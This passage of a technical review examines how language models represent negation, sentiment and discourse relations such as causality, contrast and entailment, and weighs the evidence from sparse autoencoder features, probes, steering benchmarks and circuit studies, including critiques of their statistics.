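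Brinkmann and colleagues examined only layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen and colleagues could steer negation with SAE features only in layers 4 and 13. If the model uses the shared feature before its middle layers, an SAE at layer 16 might not contain it.

Differences between the languages themselves may also contribute. All eight languages in the study by Nguyen and colleagues express negation with separate words. The 23 languages in the earlier survey include Czech, which negates a verb with a prefix, and Turkish, which uses a suffix. A feature for separate negation words might not respond to these affixes at all. Brinkmann and colleagues did not steer negation, so their results cannot show whether it does. Repeating the newer experiment on Czech and Turkish would show whether the shared feature also responds to negation inside a word.

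### How models compute negation in English

The studies so far concern how a model registers a negation, but using it correctly is harder. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after correctly answering the version without "not". They repeated the original answer ("Madrid") in 37 to 71 percent of cases. Llama-3.1-8B did worst, though it almost always preserved negation in the translation experiments, so translating "not" is evidently much easier than working out what it excludes.

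Internal activations show that a model registers negation even when its answer is wrong. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "indeed" in place of "not". The models gave the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one on only 45 to 58 percent of the negative prompts, compared with 92 to 97 percent of the others. But in at least 95 percent of pairs, "not" shifted the logits towards the right answer. For example, if the logit for "frog" is 6 higher than the logit for "dog" with "indeed" but only 1 higher with "not", the negation has had an effect even though the answer is still wrong.

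Zhou and colleagues trace many of these errors to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt contains "not". They disabled the attention heads from a given layer onwards by restricting their attention to the current token and the first one. Accuracy on the negative prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral-7B. These figures are for the best starting layer in each model, so they are somewhat optimistic, but accuracy improved in all six models.

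They then found that, by the fourth layer of Llama and Mistral, a simple classifier could tell from the activation at "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it. So an early layer had already copied information about the marker to a word in its scope. Later layers can use this copy, which supports the explanation above of how a marker feature can matter.

How the later layers process negation is less certain. A model could activate all animals and then suppress the amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes mammals and birds. Zhou and colleagues call these suppression and construction, and find both. To distinguish them, they identified the tokens that the outputs of middle-layer attention most promote or demote. For "not gas", the promoted tokens included "solid". In more than 80 percent of examples, a language model classified at least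 one of the top promoted tokens as related to the negated meaning. In just over 30 percent, it classified a demoted token as related to the original word. Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger part.

The comparison may favour construction. Each example had ten promoted tokens in each of nine layers, so requiring a match in only one of them is a lenient standard. A chance match is also more likely among the promoted tokens, because many more words are compatible with "not in Asia" than are related to "Asia".

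Yoon and colleagues give suppression a more central role. In their account, negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid", while other components keep the answer within the category of cities and promote a default answer such as "Paris". Errors occur when the suppression is too weak, which explains why models more often repeat answers they are more confident of. Part of the disagreement may come from the questions. "Not an amphibian" leaves familiar groups that a model can represent, such as mammals, but "not the capital of Spain" excludes one city and leaves no natural group.

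Yoon and colleagues also found a dense direction for negation at the last token of the prompt. Their prompts used "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", so the direction covers several explicit markers. Subtracting it in Gemma-3-12B restored the original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases. They did not look for SAE features, so whether a single feature could do the same for questions remains open.

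Zhou and colleagues used SAEs on the outputs of Llama's later MLPs. They looked for features that contributed more to the right answer in the negative version of a prompt than in the other version, and inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts. They found 13 features they could interpret, across eight of the prompts. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For one about things that are not biodegradable, another feature promoted "plastic" and "trash".

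These features have the right effect for the negated prompt, but they don't represent negation itself. The feature that promotes "Windows" would presumably also be active in ordinary text about Windows. At this stage, the model seems to represent the result of the negation with the same features it would use if the prompt had asked for that result directly. Searching for a single feature that tracks reversed meaning across all sentences could therefore fail even in a model that handles negation well, because negating "open source" and negating "biodegradable" would activate different features.

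## Sentiment

Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude that a text expresses, such as a reviewer's opinion of a film. Words such as "superb" and "awful" usually signal it, but "not awful" is faint praise, and a review can be damning without using a single negative word. A feature labelled "negative sentiment" might therefore track the valence of individual words (how pleasant or unpleasant they are on their own), the evaluation that a clause expresses, or the attitude of the writer:

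| Text | Valence of "awful", "hate" etc. | Evaluation in the last clause | Writer's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was awful. | negative | negative | negative |
| The film was not awful. | negative | neutral or mildly positive | neutral or mildly positive |
| I expected to hate it, and I didn't. | negative | neutral or mildly positive | mildly positive |
| The cast is superb, but I left after an hour. | positive | negative | negative |
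| My brother called it wonderful. | positive | positive | unknown |

In "I expected to hate it, and I didn't", a feature for word valence activates on "hate" but not in the second clause, which has no positive or negative word. Judged by the feature's highest activation, the sentence looks negative. A feature for the evaluation in each clause does better, but it gives a negative value for the expectation and a positive one for the outcome. To identify the writer's attitude, the model must also represent that the outcome overrides the expectation.

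### A single direction for sentiment

The search for a sentiment feature is older than SAEs. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes one unit in a recurrent network, an older type of language model, whose value tracked the sentiment of a film review as the network processed it. A classifier using only this unit misclassified 7.70 percent of reviews, compared with 7.12 percent for one using the whole model.

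Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a dense sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They filled a template with two positive or two negative words, as in "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", and recorded the activations at the adjective. They then used five methods to find a direction, including taking the difference between the two averages, training a linear probe, and clustering the activations without labels. Another of the five, distributed alignment search (DAS), adjusts the direction until swapping the model's value along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, so the choice of method mattered little there.

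In that layer, the direction mostly reflects whether a word is positive or negative. Tigges and colleagues took tokens from ordinary web text that had the most extreme values along the direction and had GPT-4 classify them as positive, negative or neutral. The sign of the value matched GPT-4's label for 78 to 89 percent of these tokens, depending on the method.

In later layers, the sentiment value at a word reflects negation. In "You never fail", the value at "fail" starts out negative and becomes positive. Tigges and colleagues compared the first and tenth layers on 27 negated words and found that the value had flipped in 78 to 100 percent of cases. The sample is small, but a list of positive and negative words cannot explain this result. In all the examples they print, the negation comes before the word. In "I expected to hate it, and I didn't", the denial comes after "hate" and cannot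 change the activation there, so the model would have to store the corrected evaluation at a later token.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. They took pairs of positive and negative texts and swapped only the value along the direction in one layer of Pythia-1.4B. The natural phrases came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences in which people have rated every phrase. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the swap reversed the model's answer:

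| Method for finding the direction | Template reviews | Natural phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Linear probe | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Difference of averages | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Clustering | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The direction clearly affects text unlike the template, but the drop is large. Methods whose directions looked similar in GPT-2 small's first layer also produced very different results here. DAS had an advantage because it searches for directions that influence the answer, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit. The test was also fairly easy because they kept only phrases the model had classified correctly. They suspect the direction combines several more specific sentiment features, which an SAE might separate.

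### Sentiment at commas, full stops and names

Tigges and colleagues tested where Pythia-2.8B stores sentiment by giving it short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the story ends with "John feels very". The model should assign a higher probability to "excited" than to "nervous" if John loves parties, and the reverse if he hates them.

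The important attention heads took information mainly from the comma after John's opinion, and less from the words of the opinion. They passed this information to the second mention of "John" and to "feels", where later heads read it. To measure how much the commas contributed, Tigges and colleagues inserted values from a story with the opposite opinions while holding the attention patterns fixed. Replacing the whole phrase, including the comma, reduced the difference between the two logits by 75 percent. Replacing only the words before the comma reduced it by 38 percent, and replacing only the commas reduced it by 37 percent.

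The model relied more on punctuation when more irrelevant text followed each opinion. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases before them when there was no irrelevant text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 irrelevant tokens.

Natural reviews show the same pattern. Tigges and colleagues selected Treebank sentences that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62 percent, while removing random directions changed the results by less than one percent. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so removing the sentiment direction everywhere eliminated 76 percent of the accuracy above chance, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36 percent.

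Measured by accuracy, the commas account for nearly half of the direction's effect. But removing the direction everywhere reduced the logit difference by 71 percent, while removing it at commas reduced it by 18 percent, about a quarter as much. Accuracy can exaggerate the importance of a modest shift because it changes only when an answer crosses from right to wrong.

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so any sentiment the model stores there must come from earlier words. Qwen's negation feature is similarly active at the full stops of negative sentences. The stored value might still be just a tally of positive and negative words. The stories about parties rule out a single tally for the whole text, because the two characters have opposite opinions. But a separate tally for each phrase would work, because "loves" and "hates" are enough to identify each opinion. Testing opinions such as "John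 doesn't hate parties" would show whether the model tallies words or evaluates the clause.

### Later work on emotion directions

Later research has extended the result to newer models and other emotions, but has done less to separate words from attitudes. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports emotion vectors that correlate with valence at 0.83 in the open model Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B, also open. Gemma represents valence in its early layers, while Apertus builds it up gradually through its late layers. A layer that works well for finding or steering sentiment in one model may therefore work poorly in another.

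A contrast between positive and negative texts can also pick up arousal, which is how calm or intense an emotion is. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) avoids a two-way contrast by averaging the activations for about 50 short paragraphs on each of nine emotions and taking the direction along which the nine averages differ most, which is valence. The same procedure, applied to about 450 images in an image model, gave a direction that correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings of 11,811 other images. A list of words could not explain that result, but it concerns a separate direction in an image encoder. The paper also cautions that a direction can predict sentiment without producing a model's sentiment behaviour.

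*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested behaviour by steering a model along directions from probes for joy and anger. Three human raters all perceived the intended tone. Text steered towards joy was fairly coherent, scoring 8.45 out of 10, but text steered towards anger scored 2.43 and was extremely profane. Raters can recognise swearing as negative even when the text makes no sense, so the anger result is weak evidence that the direction represents an attitude.

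### Sentiment features in sparse autoencoders

There is less evidence from SAEs. Gao and colleagues gave sentiment as an example of a feature a good SAE should find. Across their 61 classification tasks, the best single SAE features did better than the best single entries of the residual stream. This is a weak test for sentiment, because the sentiment directions Tigges and colleagues found were spread over many entries.

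*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built "emotion spaces" from groups of SAE features. These spaces predicted human ratings of emotion in several languages, and the features could also change the emotional tone of a model's text. The dictionaries therefore contain information about emotion, some of which transfers between languages. However, predicting ratings with a group of features does not show that any single feature represents a writer's attitude.

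The number of features a classifier needs is also unclear. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 1 to 512 SAE features from Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy rose with the number of features on almost all of their 113 tasks, smoothly on most and suddenly on some. The tasks include two sets of film-review sentences, Amazon reviews with and without five stars, and tweets labelled for happiness, sadness or worry. These results do not suggest that any single SAE feature captures sentiment as completely as the unit in the 2017 network seemed to.

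### Classifiers with and without an SAE

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether an SAE would help someone who needs a classifier. For each task, they ranked SAE features by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, then trained a logistic classifier on the top 16 or 128. They compared this with methods that used the raw activations, including a linear probe, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network. Both kinds of classifier used only the last token of the text.

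They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new examples. They did this once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average AUC.

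An SAE might be expected to help more when data are poor, because a few meaningful features leave less room for overfitting. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in four ways:

| Difficulty | What they varied | Result for SAE classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average improvement |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | no average improvement |
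| Wrong labels | up to half the labels flipped at random | worse than a linear probe on average |
| Shifted test data | changed language, altered names, harder examples | often worse than a linear probe |

The shifted data covered eight tasks, none about sentiment. One was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature achieved an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the model the phrase in several languages, the feature was most active in English and inactive in French. The feature's label mentions living rooms and parlours but does not indicate that its activity depends on the language.

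One result favoured the SAE. A feature that is active on ungrammatical text had similar overall accuracy to a linear probe, but did much better on sentences that a well-known grammar dataset appears to have mislabelled. The corrected labels came from a vote among three language models. A single feature can't easily fit wrong labels, which may explain its advantage, but the linear probe could also be used to find mislabelled sentences.

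### Transfer between languages and domains

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They added up each feature's activations over the whole text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on all the features. They used it to detect toxic text, harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and in most tests it did better than word counts or a linear probe on the last token. Toxicity is related to sentiment but differs from it, since a polite review can still be negative.

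Toxicity classifiers transferred only partly between languages. Those trained on English had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, 15 to 20 percent lower than those of classifiers trained on the target language. Using all features gave the best peak results, but a small selection of features did better on average across transfers and varied less.

The disagreement with Kantamneni and colleagues arises partly because Gallifant and colleagues gave the SAE classifier every token but the linear probe only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE classifiers use all tokens on 60 of their own tasks, the share of tasks on which the SAE classifiers won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent once the competing probes could also use all tokens. Recording only whether a feature was on made the SAE classifiers worse. The advantage that Gallifant and colleagues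 report may therefore owe more to the extra tokens than to the SAE, although the tasks also differ.

Neither study shows whether sentiment features transfer between domains, such as from film reviews to restaurant reviews. Gallifant and colleagues leave changes of domain to future work. Neither study reports separate results for negated, ironic or mixed reviews, so the classification results don't show which cases in the table at the start of this section a given feature would fail on.

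### Why accurate classification is not enough

A classifier can separate two classes using any difference between them, even if the task is named for a different one. Kantamneni and colleagues found several clear examples among single features. One feature achieved an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks about the topic of a news story, but they attribute its success to the length of the text. Another distinguished text by people from text by ChatGPT with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often.

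Most people who dislike a film use negative words in their reviews, so a feature that detects word valence can look like one that detects the writer's attitude. In an invented set of 100 reviews, the valence of the words matches the writer's attitude in 90, and the other 10 are ironic or negated. A perfect detector of word valence would classify 90 percent of the set correctly but misclassify all 10 reviews that distinguish word valence from attitude. A feature for the writer's attitude could have the same overall score if it made 10 mistakes spread across the set. Only separate scores for the 90 matching reviews and the 10 others would reveal the difference between the two features.

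As with causal connectives, translation alone does not remove the shortcut, because a detector of words like "horrible" and "affreux" would still do well on French reviews. French versions of "not awful" would be a better test.

### The dispute over steering

A feature that is unremarkable as a classifier might still be useful for changing what a model writes. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, cast doubt on this. Its title states the conclusion that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. The model follows an instruction, such as writing a poem, while the steering method tries to bring in a given concept. A language model then rates the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

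score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method can't succeed by repeating the concept and ignoring everything else.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs because it relied on existing automatic labels for the features. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. They also set the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas the original benchmark used one setting for all. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, and matched it for several of the sites. Asking the model to include the concept still worked better.

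Some of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts. Scores for prompting also rose, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands simple tags better than the automatic labels. However, easier labels alone would not explain why the gap between SAEs and prompting on the concept rating almost closed. Selecting the best matches shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but someone who wants to steer a particular concept needs a good feature for that concept. The method also requires labelled data, as the search for number features did.

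Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, offer a different explanation for weak steering. They show that the SAE's training objective follows from a statistical model in which each activation is a mixture of themes. On this view, features describe the themes of a text, and there is no reason to expect them to control a model's output. The Stack Exchange results are evidence against the second part of that claim, since features chosen mainly for their activation on tagged posts steered well. But the tags are topics, such as "baseball", and a model steered toward baseball can succeed by mentioning bats and pitchers.

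Sentiment is harder to control than topic. Adding "awful" to a review may change its tone without changing the verdict, and a steered review could express disappointment without using a negative word. Jørgensen and Hansen succeeded with topics but did not test sentiment, so their results don't show whether an SAE feature can control the attitude a text expresses.

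## Causality, contrast and entailment

In "The cast is superb, but I left after an hour", a reader can tell the writer's overall attitude only by noticing that the second clause overrides the first. Like causality and entailment, this kind of contrast is a relation between two clauses or sentences. The evidence that single SAE features represent such relations is much weaker than the evidence that they represent grammatical number or explicit negation.

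### Three relations and their usual signs

Two events or states are causally related if one brings about the other. Two statements contrast if they describe a difference between two things, as in "Anna is tall, but her brother is short", or if one defeats an expectation that the other raises, as in "Anna is tall, but she can't reach the shelf". One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "The surgeon waltzed" entails "A doctor danced", because surgeons are doctors and the waltz is a dance. Two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true.

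An SAE describes the activation vector at one token, so a feature can represent a relation only if the model has already combined information about both parts at that token. In "The road was icy. The car slid into a ditch", attention would have to copy information about the ice to "slid" or a later token, and the model would then have to represent that the ice explains the slide. It might not do the second step, because it can predict "slid" from having learned that cars slide on ice, without representing causality as such.

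After "The road was icy, but the car", a model will predict the next words better if it uses "but" to infer that the car stays on the road. Features for "because" and "but" are therefore clearly useful for next-token prediction, while a feature for causes that the text leaves unmarked is less useful. Wang and colleagues propose SAEs that work on chunks of text instead of single tokens. These might relax the one-token limit, but a chunk would still have to include both clauses.

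Linguists call a relation explicit if a connective signals it and implicit if the reader has to infer it. A feature for causality or contrast should respond to both, and should ignore the connective when it does another job. Entailment usually has no connective, but it does have a typical sign, since an entailed sentence often repeats words from the first one. These are the cases where the sign and the relation come apart:

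| Relation | Relation without its usual sign | Usual sign without the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The road was icy. The car slid into a ditch. | He is at home, because the lights are on. |
| Contrast | Anna is tall. Her brother is short. | Everyone but Anna left. |
| Entailment | The surgeon waltzed. → A doctor danced. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |

The lights don't cause him to be at home. Here "because" introduces the speaker's evidence. In the last example, the first sentence contains the words "the actor danced" in that order, but it was the doctor who danced.

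Researchers who extract causal claims from text have collected useful test sentences. The Webis research group distributes *AltLex*, a corpus of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences labeled for causal relations that use markers other than "because", "so" and "since". Those sentences still contain a marker, so a feature that passes a test on them might only detect a longer list of phrases.

In *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text*, Hagen, Deckers and colleagues (2025) compiled 3,415 statements that assert a causal link, deny one or do neither. "The ice did not cause the accident" would be a denial. According to Webis' *Causality Detection*, text classifiers trained without such denials mistake them for causal claims more than ten times as often as classifiers trained with them. Causal vocabulary can therefore mislead even a classifier trained on labelled examples of causality,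 and an SAE is trained without labels.

### The causality feature in Llama-3.1-8B

The survey of linguistic phenomena by Jing and colleagues includes a causality feature, number 53236 in layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. In an earlier version of the study, *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models* (2025), the causality feature was number 223621 in the same layer. That earlier feature had perfect PS and PN scores on two sets of sentence pairs, so perfect scores evidently did not settle which feature represents causality.

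They tested feature 53236 in the same way as the features for past tense and politeness, using GPT-4o to compare the generated texts. When they set the feature to 10, causality became more prominent in 32 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent for random features. When they set it to 0, causality became less prominent in 40 percent, compared with 36 percent for random features.

To combine the two results, Jing and colleagues define a feature intervention confidence (FIC). Let T be the success rate for the chosen feature and R the rate for random features. The effects of enhancing and ablating the feature are then

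E(enhance) = (T − R) / (1 − R)

E(ablate) = (T − R) / T

and FIC is their harmonic mean:

FIC = 2 × E(enhance) × E(ablate) / (E(enhance) + E(ablate))

For causality, E(enhance) is (0.32 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.15 and E(ablate) is (0.40 − 0.36)/0.40 = 0.10, which gives an FIC of 0.12. The politeness feature has an FIC of 0.47, and the past-tense feature has an FIC of 0.08.

The two effects are on different scales. The first divides the gain by the room for improvement over random features, and the second divides it by the chosen feature's success rate. If ablation also used the first formula, its effect would be 0.04/0.64 = 0.06 and FIC would fall to 0.09.

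The treatment of negative effects is a bigger problem, because a strong effect in the wrong direction can score higher than a weak effect in the right one. When an intervention does the opposite of what it should, Jing and colleagues drop the minus sign and halve the value, so that one weak result does not reduce the whole score to zero. If ablating the causality feature had made causality more prominent, with an effect of −0.40, the formula would count this as 0.20, and FIC would rise from 0.12 to 0.17.

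### How uncertain the result is

Jing and colleagues describe 50 experiments, but the percentages for past tense, linking verbs, similes, politeness and causality are all multiples of four. There are 20 of these percentages. With 50 trials behind each, about half should have been numbers such as 34 or 38, so 25 trials are much more likely. The table gives approximate 95 percent intervals for the difference between the causality feature and random features, on the assumption that the trials are independent:

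| Intervention | Difference | Interval with 50 trials | Interval with 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature set to 10 | 12 points | −5 to 29 | −12 to 36 |
| Feature set to 0 | 4 points | −15 to 23 | −23 to 31 |

All four intervals include zero. The whole ablation effect comes from one text in 25 trials, and if GPT-4o had judged it differently, E(ablate) and FIC would both have been zero. Detecting a true difference of 12 points four times out of five would take about 200 trials per condition, and detecting a difference of 4 points would take about 2,300.

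A larger experiment of the same kind would still not settle the main question. GPT-4o's instructions defined the prominence of causality partly by the frequency and precision of connectives such as "because", "therefore" and "thus". A feature could therefore succeed just by making the model write "because" more often.

### What the sentence pairs reward

Jing and colleagues give no example of a causality pair in their paper, but their instructions for editing sentences suggest a problem. Removing causality from a sentence conflicts with changing as little else as possible. The smallest edit to "He fell because it was icy" is to delete "because", which gives "He fell. It was icy." Most readers would still think the ice caused the fall.

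Some published pairs do preserve the relation in this way. In one pair for the Chinese causative construction, which is separate from causality in their list, the original sentence means "This accident caused traffic to be completely paralysed" and the edited version means "Traffic was completely paralysed because of this accident". Both state the same cause and differ only in grammatical construction. *LinguaLens Data*, the public collection of the pairs, contains similar edits for active verbs, such as changing "She eats an apple every morning" to "An apple is eaten by her every morning".

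That is a reasonable way to isolate a construction, but for causality it would select the wrong feature. If the edit removes only the causal marker, a perfect causality feature would be active in both sentences of the pair. Its PN would then be zero, while a feature that only detects causal connectives would score perfectly. Whether the causality pairs have this flaw depends on how often the editors removed the cause itself instead of its marker.

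It is also unclear which language the pairs were in. Causality appears only among the 46 Chinese phenomena in the list of 145, but GPT-4o's definition of it includes English connectives. If Jing and colleagues chose the feature using Chinese sentences and tested it on English text, imperfect transfer between the languages could explain some of the feature's weakness.

### A contrast feature

The same survey includes a feature for adversativity, the relation that "but" and "however" express. It was active on 76 of 80 adversative sentences and on none of the 320 control sentences, which expressed sequence, cause, parallel or condition. The feature therefore doesn't respond to connectives or two-clause sentences in general.

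However, each of these relations has its own typical words, so a detector of "but" and its synonyms would produce the same result. The earlier version of the study reports that removing the contrast turned off an adversativity feature in layer 24 every time (PN of 100 percent), while restoring it turned the feature back on 87.5 percent of the time (PS). The failures might be sentences with an unusual connective or none, and sorting them by wording would be an easy way to learn what the feature detects.

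Examples of implicit contrast are easy to make from ordinary text by finding pairs of sentences in which the second begins with "However" and deleting that word, as in "The method works on large datasets. It fails on small ones." The deleted word provides the label. The contrast in these pairs may be harder to recognize than in naturally implicit ones, because writers tend to leave out a connective when the relation is obvious.

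### Circuits for discourse relations

The most detailed study of how a language model uses connectives is *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025), which does not use SAEs. Miao and Kan looked for circuits in GPT-2 medium that handle discourse relations, such as cause, contrast and example, which link the parts of a text. Their circuits are made of edges, which are connections from the output of one attention head or MLP to the input of another. They chose edges to study processing across the whole model instead of local activity.

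Miao and Kan give the model two possible endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", and then the start of a sentence. The first ending is correct after "Bob is hungry, so", and the second is correct after "Bob is hungry, but". These prompts form a minimal pair, differing only in the connective. Miao and Kan took the first clauses and original endings from annotated collections of text and had GPT-4o-mini write the alternative endings, producing 27,754 examples in total.

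They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each edge contributes to the choice. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

g = (output of u with "so" − output of u with "but") · (gradient of the score at v)

where the score is the logit of the original ending minus that of the alternative, measured on the prompt with "but". The edges with the largest estimates, positive or negative, form the circuit. Inserting their values from the "so" prompt into the "but" prompt should make the model choose the canteen visit.

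For most relations, circuits with about 0.2 percent of the model's connections reached a faithfulness of around 90 percent. Faithfulness is the score after the insertion divided by the full model's score on the "so" prompt. Without any insertion, it is negative because the model scores the other ending higher. The average score was 7.07 in favour of the original ending with the original connective and 6.59 in favour of the alternative ending with the other connective, so faithfulness starts at about −93 percent.

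Miao and Kan also tested a circuit for an unrelated task, completing "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" with "John". It reached a faithfulness of about 50 percent. Because faithfulness starts at −93 here rather than 0, that score covers roughly three quarters of the distance to 100, not half. Much of the change in the model's choice therefore seems not to require mechanisms specific to discourse, perhaps because both tasks involve picking out something from earlier in the prompt.

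The remaining gap was largest for contrast and causality, so these relations may need more specialised processing than simple continuation with "and". But the circuits for any two relations shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges. A merged circuit for reasons and results performed at least as well as the separate ones. Miao and Kan attribute this to overfitting in relations that are difficult for the model.

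Miao and Kan also compared these circuits with circuits for five simpler properties, including negation, synonymy and coreference (two expressions that refer to the same thing). In the lower layers, every edge in the discourse circuits also belonged to at least one of the simpler circuits. Edges found only in the discourse circuits ran mainly from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20. Miao and Kan conclude that the lower layers handle general linguistic properties and the higher layers handle discourse relations. But they compared only five properties, so an edge found only in the discourse circuits could still serve some other simple property.

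### Connectives in every prompt

Every prompt contains a connective, so these circuits could depend on the connective alone. Deleting it would not produce an implicit version of the task, because only the connective determines which ending is correct. Without it, both endings are acceptable after "Bob is hungry".

The model could match the connective to an ending without relating the two clauses. GPT-4o-mini was instructed not to repeat the connective in the ending and to use "negation or contrastive signal" when the relation was a contrast. One ending for "but" reads "most other employees were not granted any wage increase". A model could do well on such examples by pairing "but" with whichever ending contains "not". Miao and Kan found that the circuits for most relations overlapped substantially with their circuit for negation, which is consistent with this shortcut but does not establish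 that the model uses it.

The circuits transferred well between theories of discourse, which might seem to be evidence of abstraction. Miao and Kan built them from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text, and applied them to three other collections, two of which follow different theories with their own lists of relations. With about 200 edges, the transferred circuits performed almost as well as circuits built on the new collections. The hardest collection was a set of chat messages from players of a board game, on which circuits with 100 edges reached only 50 percent faithfulness.

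To make the transfer possible, however, Miao and Kan mapped each relation in the other theories to a Penn relation and its fixed connective. Five relations in one theory (cause, justification, evidence, motivation and comment) all become "because", though only the first means that one event brings about another. The transfer shows that the circuit for "because" works in different kinds of text, including sentences like "He is at home, because the lights are on", where a causality feature should not activate.

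The study also had to train GPT-2 medium to do the task. After training only on the format, the model chose the right ending in 46 to 58 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50. Further training on half of the Penn examples raised this to 80 percent. Some of the circuit may come from that training and be absent from the ordinary model.

These results are useful to SAE research mainly because they indicate where to look for relevant features. An edge carries everything that one component sends to another, which may include many features, so a circuit of edges cannot show whether any single feature represents contrast. Researchers could instead build circuits from SAE features in the middle layers, using a larger model that can do the task without extra training.

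An implicit task would instead have to leave out the connective and make the model infer the relation from the clauses. For example, given "Bob is hungry. The canteen is closed", the model would choose between "but" and "so" as the missing connective. A feature would be a good candidate for contrast if it were active at "closed" in this text and after an explicit "but", yet inactive in "Everyone but Anna left".

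### Entailment and contradiction

Dedicated studies of SAE features for entailment or contradiction are hard to find and may not exist. The closest evidence comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, whose 113 classification tasks include two related to entailment. Both come from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. MNLI tests whether one sentence entails another, and QNLI tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

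Their classifiers used the last token, where the model could have combined information from both sentences. But a high score on MNLI would not show that any single feature represents entailment, because a classifier with up to 128 features could combine signs of entailment such as repeated words and the absence of "not".

Kantamneni and colleagues trained a classifier for QNLI on eight SAE features and tested it on an existing set of harder examples. A language model then ranked the eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task. Using only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the harder examples by 0.052, so at least some of the other seven detected patterns that did not carry over. The top-ranked feature need not represent entailment, because a sentence can answer a question without following from anything. A feature that detects a match in topic, or text in the form of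 an answer, might also do well.

A feature for "not" can look like a feature for contradiction, because the simplest way to contradict "The doctor danced" is "The doctor did not dance". Neuronpedia has a feature labeled "phrases indicating negation or contradiction", which combines the two. A test to separate them needs contradictions without a negative word, such as "The doctor danced all evening" and "The doctor sat still all evening", and compatible pairs that contain one, such as "The doctor danced" and "The actor did not dance".

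### An experiment for entailment features

The best test pairs would keep the second sentence fixed and change only the first, so that the text at the point of measurement is identical:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| The actor near the doctor danced. | The actor danced. | yes |
| The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | no |
| The doctor thanked the actor. | The actor was thanked by the doctor. | yes |
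| The actor thanked the doctor. | The actor was thanked by the doctor. | no |
| The surgeon waltzed. | A doctor danced. | yes |
| The nurse waltzed. | A doctor danced. | no |

In the first two rows, the first sentences contain the same words in a different order, so a detector of repeated words would treat them alike. A feature could still succeed there by checking whether both sentences begin with the same noun, but that rule gives the wrong answer for the sentences about thanking. In the last two rows, "nurse" is closely associated with "doctor" but does not entail it, so a feature for related words should fail.

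Researchers would record every feature's activation at the final full stop, select the features that best identify entailment on some kinds of sentence pair, and test them on the other kinds, then on translated pairs. They should use only pairs that the model itself classifies correctly. If the model cannot work out who danced, the absence of an entailment feature is weak evidence about SAEs.

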